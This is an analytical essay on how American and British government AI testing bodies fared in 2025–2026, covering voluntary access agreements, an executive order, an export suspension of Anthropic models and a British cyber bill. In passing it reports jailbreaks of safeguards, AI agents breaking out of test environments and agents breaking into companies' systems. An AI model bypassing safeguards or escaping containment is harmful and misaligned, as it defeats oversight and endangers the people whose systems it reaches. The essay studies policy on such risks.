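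Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reported that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao was right about the aims, since the list of tasks had changed, but the advocacy group had a point about the daily work. Under Biden, for example, the institute already chaired a taskforce that, according to NIST, brought in the Defense Department, the Energy Department and its laboratories, and other agencies to test models for threats to national security.

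The joint work with the companies continued. In September 2025 NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reported that both companies had made concrete security improvements because of tests the centre carried out with the British institute. OpenAI wrote that it had worked with the centre for more than a year, under both administrations, and had recently expanded the partnership. Anthropic credited the testers with challenging its assumptions and showing where it needed more evidence about threats. These accounts come from the parties themselves, but they show that the agreements survived the change of president and the centre's change of name.

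### Pressure from the government

Some of the American evidence counts against the self-restraint claim. The institute published its finding that users could get around Sonnet's safeguards, and Anthropic was still giving the institute's testers access to its systems a year later. But the finding was fairly mild, and nobody knows how Anthropic would have reacted if the institute had argued against a launch in a report.

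The better-documented pressure came from the government. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* relays a WIRED account of a NIST exercise in October 2024, in which about 40 researchers attacked several AI systems and found 139 new ways around their safeguards. NIST never published the study, reportedly to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. The exercise was separate from the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the account is second-hand. If the account is accurate, NIST did restrain itself, but because of political pressure. Meta's Llama was among the systems attacked, so the decision also spared a developer some embarrassment, whatever the motive.

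Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the government had renegotiated the 2024 memoranda to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan. Members of both parties then wrote to the administration about reports of further interference. A letter published by Senator Budd's office (2026) concerned reports that the centre had received orders to stop publishing its test findings, and Khanna (2026) asked why the White House had removed the centre's leaders.

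On this record, the change of government altered the centre's aims far more than OpenAI or Anthropic visibly did. The developers may still have influenced the change. The new mission made the centre "industry's primary point of contact" in the government, which suits the companies, and an administration that wants to please them can pass their wishes on to an institute without any company threatening to withhold a model. An outsider can't easily separate this influence from the administration's own dislike of regulation. The centre's silence is therefore poor evidence for the self-restraint claim in its original form, because the centre had at least two parties to worry about.

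A compulsory access power would have stopped developers from shutting the testers out, but the commerce secretary could still have rewritten the centre's tasks. To prevent that, Congress would have had to write the centre's mission into law, along with either a duty to publish or a director whom the president could not easily dismiss.

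## The United States in 2026: wider testing and a ban on licensing

On 5 May 2026 the American centre, then still called CAISI, announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let the centre test models before public release, assess them again afterwards and do other research with the companies.

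By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other agencies could participate, and the tests could take place in classified environments. In a classified setting, testers can in principle ask the dangerous questions that British testers replaced with harmless ones in 2023.

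These terms weaken the information claim but add little to the centre's authority. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the aims of the agreements, so a company that gets a bad result decides for itself what to do about it. The announcement mentions no minimum testing period and no consequence for a company that declines to share a model. NIST did not say how many of the 40 evaluations came before a launch, or whether any developer had postponed a launch because of an evaluation.

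### Executive Order 14409

Four weeks later, on 2 June, Trump addressed access himself by signing Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its provisions on new models concern their cyber abilities, roughly how well they can find and exploit flaws in software. Trump gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up a system for dealing with the models with the strongest cyber abilities.

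That system includes classified benchmark tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model crosses the tests' threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the agency that defends civilian government networks.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can choose those partners with the government. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company that gave access for a single day would still comply. The release to partners may also come well before the public launch, so the public may get a different version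 from the one the government tested.

The order does not mention CAISI. The Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work and consult other officials, including the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* relayed reports that officials had pushed to keep national security work on AI with the traditional security agencies.

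Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony at the last moment. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight campaign against it by Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who reportedly dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to get in the way of the American lead over China. The draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days with a covered model. Some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR, and Trump settled on 30. The only other notable change BGR found was the addition of the commerce secretary to the chain of consultation, which in the draft had gone straight to the director of NIST. The draft had already ruled out mandatory licensing, although some officials had publicly compared the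 plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines.

Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won only a delay, because Trump then signed practically the same document. The text is nearly the same, but the cut in the window from 90 days to 30 matters to testers. The British institute's deepest evaluations take several weeks, so 30 days may not leave time for a second round after the developer has fixed what the testers found, as 90 days would have.

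Musk's company had signed its agreement with CAISI about two weeks before he lobbied against the draft. He and Zuckerberg could put their case to the White House, so neither had to hint to CAISI that it might lose its access. An institute could therefore lose influence to developers without softening its findings.

The ban on licensing, in section 3(c), is narrower than that label suggests. The section may not be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so an agency can't cite the order as its authority for making a developer get permission before a release. But the section doesn't remove powers that agencies have from other sources, and the order's general provisions expressly preserve agencies' legal authority. The centre had no such authority, but its parent department did and used it ten days after Trump signed the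 order.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only a small group of trusted organisations could use, for defensive work. On 12 June the company received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer. It later explained that it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

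The government caused the suspension, but it was not acting on a test by its own centre. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found prompts that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic, the US government, the British institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in the weeks before the launch, and none of them had found a method that broke the safeguards broadly.

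This appears to support the information claim, since government testers examined the model before launch and an outside company then found a hole. The strength of that support depends on how serious the hole was. Anthropic reports that every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration, though it had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. If Anthropic is right, the testers either missed something minor or saw it and judged it minor. The government's position is harder to assess because the letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of the security concern.

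CAISI is known to have taken part in the dispute only after the directive. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also refuses more harmless requests from programmers. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable became available again the next day.

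In this case, a developer changed a product and a government test was part of the process, but the pressure to change it came from the export order. It is unclear how much CAISI's opinion counted in the decision to lift the controls. If CAISI really thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, its view was an argument against the suspension. CAISI could give its opinion of the safeguards, but the department above it decided whether the model stayed on sale.

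Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as Gokkoyun (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. This comes close to licensing, but Section 3(c) did not prevent it because the authority came from export law. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites Politico's report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. Presumably these requests came before the directive, since Fable was already offline afterwards. If so, the government compelled Anthropic to do what it had declined to do voluntarily, and the company's right to refuse gave it very little protection. Bove also notes that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the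 year, after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. This history makes it hard to be sure that the government acted only on security grounds.

Anthropic made new promises when the controls ended. It will give the government expanded early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and will lend technical staff during the tests. It will also report serious jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and set aside computing power for government research. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes a letter in which Lutnick reportedly wrote that the company had agreed to collaborate on future releases and to notify the government of malicious activity. Anthropic's published promises include no penalty for breaking them.

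The company went further and asked for "strong regulation" that applied equally to all frontier developers. On 12 June it had written that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. This doesn't fit the view that the industry relies on voluntary agreements to keep testers weak. But the company had just had to withdraw its best models overnight, so it had good reason to prefer a predictable law to another surprise letter.

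### The staggered launch of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited the launch of its new model family, GPT-5.6. Quartz (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, had asked the company to stagger the release, and that 20 partners were to get access first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access one customer at a time. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a looser procedure in which OpenAI shared names and the government gave feedback. The arrangement resembles the choice of trusted partners in Trump's order, but it came about five weeks before the framework was due.

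OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary and temporary, and objected to making this kind of process the "long-term default". CAISI tested the model during the limited preview, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The company then announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. It had already planned two more weeks of its own human testing before a wide launch, so the government's request may have delayed the launch only slightly. There is no public sign that CAISI's tests changed the model. The restriction preceded the tests, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that testing took place but described no findings.

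Axios wrote that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release. The official cited the June order as barring mandatory licensing. This is compatible with Lutnick's use of the word "approve" a week earlier, because Fable, unlike GPT-5.6, was under a legal order that only the government could lift. Still, OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose its best models, so refusing the request would have been bold. But fear can't be the whole explanation, because a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the directive against Anthropic (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

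Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI and later became a critic, described the result as an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Others pointed out that companies had no published criteria to rely on and no way to appeal a decision. Ball's description fits Fable better than GPT-5.6, but the complaint about criteria applies to both. When Trump signed the order at the start of June, Senator Bernie Sanders thought that a voluntary scheme did "almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, feared that officials would use it to gain control over developers. Officials did gain some control that month, though their strongest tool was export law rather than the order.

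### The framework of August

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework is unclassified, although its benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The White House had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

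Outsiders therefore can't tell which models, if any, the NSA's director has designated, whether a developer has used the 30-day window, or what part CAISI plays. In early July the Financial Times reported, in a passage the Center for AI Safety quoted, that CAISI and the NSA would "play a crucial role in setting and monitoring the standards". If that plan survived, CAISI has helped write standards that are closer to a rule than anything it had produced before, but outsiders can't read them.

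Keeping the benchmarks secret makes sense, because a developer could otherwise train its model to pass them. That reason does not apply to the terms of access, such as how long the tests last, what a company must hand over and what happens after a bad result.

The tests also have a narrow purpose. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, describes them as a way to gauge how well a model could attack computer systems, and notes that the framework arrived weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into real companies. Testing how well a model can hack when told to reveals little about whether it will hack without being asked.

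### Whether voluntary testing hardens into an expected practice

Some lawyers who advise companies on AI thought the system could become binding in practice without a new law. Ropes & Gray, an American law firm, warned clients that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to "harden into de facto standards of care". A standard of care is the level of caution that a court expects of a reasonable company in a negligence case, and common industry practice is often evidence of it. If most developers let the government test their models before release, one that refused might have to justify its refusal in court after an accident. The firm also expected companies that stayed out to face informal pressure and damage to their reputations.

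Trump's order has no penalty for staying out of the framework, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a note from the law firm Skadden, think companies that do so could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity resources early and becoming trusted partners. The British memoranda rule out any effect on public contracts, while Trump's order contains no such assurance. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues add that the framework could become the foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

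The commercial argument seems stronger than the one about negligence, which is weakened by the framework's secrecy. A court could ask whether a company had offered its model for testing, but could not easily ask whether the model had met a classified threshold. Ropes & Gray point out that developers may not know the threshold beforehand either. The practice most likely to become established is therefore letting the government test models, without agreement on what they must pass. Even this practice may not extend to foreign companies, which might not want to submit their models to an American intelligence agency, a problem Ropes & Gray also raise.

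The events of June fit the prediction only in part. Within a month of the order, OpenAI had accepted a White House request to restrict a launch, and Anthropic, which had a binding order against it, had promised broader access. Neither was simply following its competitors. Law firms have some reason to dwell on such risks because they sell advice about them, but they may have underestimated how quickly officials would apply pressure directly. A custom that depends on this pressure could fade under another president, or it could last, as the 2024 memoranda did when the government changed.

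If the custom lasts, the centre will have contributed to a practice that developers feel obliged to follow, though it never had the power to impose one. Its contribution may be small, because under the order the NSA's director decides which models are covered, which is the part of the practice most like a rule.

### A small centre without a director

In November the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* described a centre in poor condition. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, presumably Chris Fall, whom NIST quoted as director in May, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre had also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking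 why.

It also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that Trump had ordered federal agencies on 29 September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Under the accord, a voluntary agreement signed the same day, companies set up their own controls and use outside auditors. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology organisation, asked the Associated Press what role government testing would play if companies could rely on their own evaluators.

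Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that this would politicise the centre's decisions and that its findings might be altered or muted to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the centre.

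This weakness seems to come mainly from the government's control over the centre, not from the centre's dependence on developers. If the centre were weak mainly because it could not risk upsetting developers, the damage should appear first in its access, as refused models, shorter tests or companies that left. In the visible record for 2026, however, three more companies signed, developers frequently removed safeguards for the testers, and Anthropic promised to provide more. Meanwhile the centre lost two directors, its published reports and, on paper, the leading role in testing for cyber risks. The government controlled all of these, as it did the centre's small budget.

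OpenAI's behaviour also suggests that developers do not benefit from a weak testing centre. By August the company had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It may have had its own reasons, since it wanted a "repeatable process" for future launches, and a well-funded civilian centre that cannot block a release is easier to work with than an export control office. But those reasons would still lead a developer to want the centre to be strong, at least technically.

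The government's decisions explain most of the centre's decline, but developers influenced some of the policy around it by lobbying, which a compulsory access power would not have prevented. Musk and Zuckerberg helped to stop the first draft of the order, and the president responded to industry complaints by cutting the testing window by two thirds. Anthropic wrote that it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach behind the order.

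Part of the weakness is scientific, which neither explanation accounts for. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even on tasks as simple as booking a flight. Older methods check whether the agent booked the right flight and can miss a serious mistake along the way. A larger budget and a director who stayed in the job would help with this.

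Of the institute's losses, the halt to publication is the one developers had the most to gain from, since a bad report embarrasses the company that made the model. The reports that reached Congress described an order to stop, which suggests that the decision came from above. The text of the renegotiated agreements would be better evidence. If it lets a company veto the publication of a finding, developers were partly responsible for the halt, and the explanation based on the institute's dependence on them would become much more plausible.

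## September 2026: Washington asks developers to withhold models from British testers

In April 2026, the British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to get Claude Mythos Preview, the first of Anthropic's Mythos models, for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. Anthropic had just announced the model but kept it off the market because it feared that people could use it to find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. Instead, it shared the model with 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair weak points first.

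The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a company's network, which takes a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Two days later the government sent business leaders an open letter about the risk and how to respond. Other European governments had far less information. *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, published by The Decoder, cites a Politico survey of eight national cybersecurity agencies. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model.

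Britain had got all this without any legal power, and Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, thought legal power was what the response lacked. The institute could warn companies about Mythos but could not set conditions on how Anthropic used or shared it, and its researchers received no information about how the leading models were trained. Still, ministers were proud of the access. On 16 June, four days after the American export directive made Anthropic take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release.

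### The model the institute did not get

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. In August The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* had relayed a CNBC report, based on two anonymous sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI needed White House approval for the lists of organisations allowed to use their most restricted models. The White House called the arrangement voluntary. The British government seems to have anticipated that it might lose access to the newest models. Also in August, the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the ministries' work, ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of such a loss, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

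On 9 September the Financial Times reported that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1, citing a British government source who described fears that this might be the start of a trend. Some officials suspected Anthropic had acted at Washington's request, but nobody had confirmed it. Anthropic declined to comment. The week before, it had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible.

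The prime minister, Andy Burnham, was asked about the report in the House of Commons that day. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* quotes him as replying that AI posed risks to national security and could also help reduce them. He did not answer the question about access. The Cabinet Office pointed out that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release only the week before.

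Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September to ask for an urgent meeting, having first requested one in July. In a letter to a parliamentary committee in September, de Zoete acknowledged that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had made clear to the institute that no organisation outside the United States had the model. The letter officially confirmed that the British government had lost access to this model, but it left open whether the decision was Anthropic's own.

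ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time that Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, but the company very probably released Claude 3 without a British test in 2024. The article also mentions that the institute had recently published a post on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" with Mythos 5. Anthropic is unlikely to have withheld the next model in retaliation for that post, because it had already admitted that its agents had broken out of test environments, and it was withholding Mythos 5.1 from every foreign organisation, including those that had published nothing on the subject.

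### The White House request

Politico offered a more plausible explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers until the US government had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, a Reuters story, attributes Politico's report to an unnamed person familiar with the matter and an unnamed senior administration official. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partner countries received the models.

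The next day a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. This makes the report more credible, but the official was again anonymous. OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House replied immediately. On the record, the British government neither confirmed nor denied a request, and said the institute was still working closely with the US government and both companies.

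Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the American official as also telling Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That seems inconsistent with what happened in April. Farrell wrote two weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement that the White House was reportedly still seeking the model for government agencies, and by then the British institute had already published its results. The remark could be true of the months after June. The British test of Astra does not contradict it, because OpenAI may have shown the model to the American government first. Trump's June order set out a similar sequence, in which the government gets a covered model before the developer's other trusted partners do. However, none of the officials quoted linked the request to that order.

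It is not entirely clear which models were affected. The request covered new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the institute confirmed the absence of only one, Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted a second model within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. This was most likely Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched on 22 September, two days before Politico's report, though Kelly's headline said only that the companies "could" withhold models. What happened to OpenAI's releases that month is even less certain, since neither OpenAI nor the institute confirmed that the company had held one back.

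### Seventeen days, or forty

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest. He had reportedly lobbied for the reversal. He also credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

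Narayan's statement about testing a Google model does not prove that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies in Politico's report, had resumed sharing theirs. The Indian Express noted that he did not list all the models under test, and press accounts of the speech do not mention Mythos 5.1. He also spoke of Britain working with Washington "to retain access", as though it had never lost any, and ministers have never confirmed a loss of access beyond Mythos 5.1.

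Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's, but the request must have been made before Politico reported it. After Mythos 5.1 launched, the institute went at least 40 days without a model that it would probably have received in the spring. In April it had needed six days to publish findings that the government could pass on to businesses.

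Officials and ministers were careful in public throughout. In late September they played down the request's effect while Burnham was at the United Nations in New York, where he proposed a leading role for the institute in AI safety and met Trump. This looks like the self-restraint that critics expect of a body that depends on access, except that here ministers held back, and they had to avoid offending the American government. Narayan was franker once access had returned. When Bloomberg asked him how durable the arrangement was, he said that anyone reliant on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

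### Whether a British law would have kept the models coming

If Politico's account is right, an institute can lose access to a developer's models even when the developer is willing to provide it. The usual argument against access agreements assumes that the developer decides to end them, but in September the developers seem to have been willing to continue. Anthropic had given the British institute Mythos Preview, OpenAI had given it Astra, and both had signed memoranda with the British government. Washington was not a party to those memoranda, but it asked developers to withhold models, and at least one company apparently complied, three months after an export directive had shut down that company's best models. Anthropic may also have had its own reasons, but it gave none in public.

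Britain had no law that could have stopped this, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that giving the institute a right to models would take legislation. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute had proposed one form of it, making access a condition of doing business in Britain. A condition that applied only to models sold in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because no British organisation could get the model. Parliament could write a broader law covering every frontier model made by any company with British customers. Under such a law, Anthropic would have faced a penalty for withholding Mythos 5.1, taken from its ordinary sales of Claude in Britain.

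A law of that kind would probably have helped against a request. A company that wanted to keep working with the British testers could have told the White House that the law required it, and the White House would have found it awkward to insist because it calls its arrangements voluntary. The law would have helped much less against an order like the export directive of June. Security experts protested against that directive in an open letter with 42 signatures, described in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, but Anthropic obeyed it. Had a British statute required access at the same time, Anthropic would have had to break one country's law, and its headquarters, most of its staff and its most important regulators are American. British officials could have fined it but could not have obtained the model. Britain might have somewhat more leverage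 over Google DeepMind, which is based in London, though its parent company is American.

A new penalty on American companies might also have made it harder for Britain to recover its access by persuasion. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme" in the same week as Politico's report, and his administration had told its own centre to oppose burdensome foreign rules. Persuasion did work, but only after several weeks, and only because the administration was prepared to listen.

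On 12 October, Narayan was asked whether domestic safeguards were futile without closer alignment with the United States. He said Britain had to work internationally but would go further than its allies where public safety required it (LBC, *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*). The government has since moved to give its testers legal powers through a new clause on AI companies.

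### Proposals to rely less on early access

Some of the work that Narayan announced in the same speech would not depend on access to models before release. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the institute would work with the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and the National Cyber Security Centre on ways to contain incidents caused by AI agents. Narayan also suggested that Britain could use its experience in semiconductor design to develop techniques for AI verification, which checks that AI systems comply with rules and standards. He presented these as additions to the testing of unreleased models. Later that month, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

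Cavanaugh and Camilleri made the fullest case for change in November. They think the institute has been highly effective, but the events of September proved to them that it can no longer take privileged access for granted. It also faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. They want it to put more effort into areas where its value does not depend on developers' goodwill.

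One such area is the British market for AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems for their makers or buyers. Other national institutes and independent testers, including some in the United States, already use Inspect, the institute's free software for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that with steady government funding it could become the industry's standard tool. They suggest that the institute could also help write the requirements for firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure, and that the UK Accreditation Service could certify the firms that meet them. They cite a government estimate that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. They also want the institute to work with ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, on neglected problems such as verification and ways to identify AI agents and trace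 what they do.

The assurance plan could bring the institute closer to making rules than its tests have. If testing firms needed certification to win public contracts, they would have to meet requirements that the institute had helped to write. Those requirements would not bind developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concede that ministers would have to widen the institute's remit deliberately, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff.

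Their proposals would leave the institute with useful work during another interruption, but they would not replace what it lost in September. Private testers need access to models too, and a certified British firm would have had no better claim to Mythos 5.1 than the institute had. Testing models after release, as any customer can, does not help with models that developers never sell to the public, and they have been withholding the ones they consider most dangerous. The institute's standing also owes much to results like those of April. If it lost access to the newest models, its tools and advice might gradually become less relevant to them.

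The government has not chosen between the two approaches. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, citing a letter from the institute. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter as saying that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". The criticism was general, but it was unwelcome to developers and came seven weeks after the institute regained access. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered companies the institute's help with independent evaluation of their models and asked them to be transparent.

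## Britain's move to give its testers legal powers

When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the British institute had no law to rely on, although the government had promised one nearly two years earlier. In November 2024 Hersey reported that the institute wanted to work with more companies and that the promised legislation would make this easier. By February 2025 the bill had been delayed, and ministers had still not introduced it in late 2026.

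People who want a "statutory footing" for the institute want different things. Parliament could write the institute's tasks into law but still let developers refuse to share their models. It could also give the institute a right to demand models. Going further and letting the institute delay a release would make it a regulator, contrary to its founding paper.

In August 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Reuters that ministers would consider binding rules if the voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. He also said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. Together, these remarks are an argument for waiting, since a law would come only if the agreements failed, and they seemed to be working. This is some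 evidence that access agreements can keep an institute from gaining legal powers. But the government had another reason to avoid legislation, because it wanted to make Britain Europe's leading destination for AI investment.

Within weeks the institute had lost access to at least one model. Narayan had not said what would count as failure, so it was hard to hold him to his condition.

Some parliamentary committees had already pressed the government to act. In July, after the American export directive, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned in *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* that the country could not count on its allies for critical technology. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, spoke of Britain having its access cut off "at the whim of its partners". In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights pointed out in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to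 address severe human rights risks* that British regulators could not test AI systems before release or block their release. It called for an AI bill and a single AI regulator, with lighter duties for low-risk systems.

### A clause in the cyber security bill

The government instead added AI to a bill written for another purpose. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates 2018 rules that require operators of essential services to protect their computer networks. Ministers announced it in July 2024 and introduced it in November 2025. *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025), by the law firm Hunton, explains that the bill would extend the rules to data centres and to companies that manage other firms' IT. Regulators could also designate a supplier as "critical" and hold it to minimum security standards. Companies would have to notify their regulator of a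 significant incident within 24 hours and report on it within 72. Fines for serious breaches would depend on turnover. Twelve regulators, each with its own sector, enforce the regime, according to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*.

The bill was not written with AI developers in mind. When the House of Lords debated it on 14 July 2026, the government's speaker listed the newly regulated businesses, including data centres, IT service providers and companies that manage the flow of electricity to smart appliances, according to a record available from Westminster Brief. The same month, senior lawmakers warned that the bill did not deal effectively with AI, MLex reported in *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*.

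After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into other companies' systems, members of the Lords tried to add AI to the bill. Lionel Tarassenko proposed three amendments on statutory powers for the institute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. John Birt wanted a single Office for Cyber Resilience to replace the separate regulators. Others proposed a "kill switch" that would let a minister, as a last resort, order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or human life. The government opposed the single regulator and rejected the kill switch. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" (Mondaq, 2026).

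Narayan announced the government's own amendments on 12 October. Infosecurity Magazine reported that they would cover "loss-of-control" risks, including the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and ensure that serious incidents could be properly reviewed afterwards. The government tabled the new clause a week later, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

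Commentators disagree about how much power the clause gives. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make developers test their models. Miller, chief technology officer of the AI security company HelmGuard, describes a much narrower power in *Cyber security*, under which the government could gather information when an incident resulted from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Telecompaper also describes the clause's purpose as learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing more of them.

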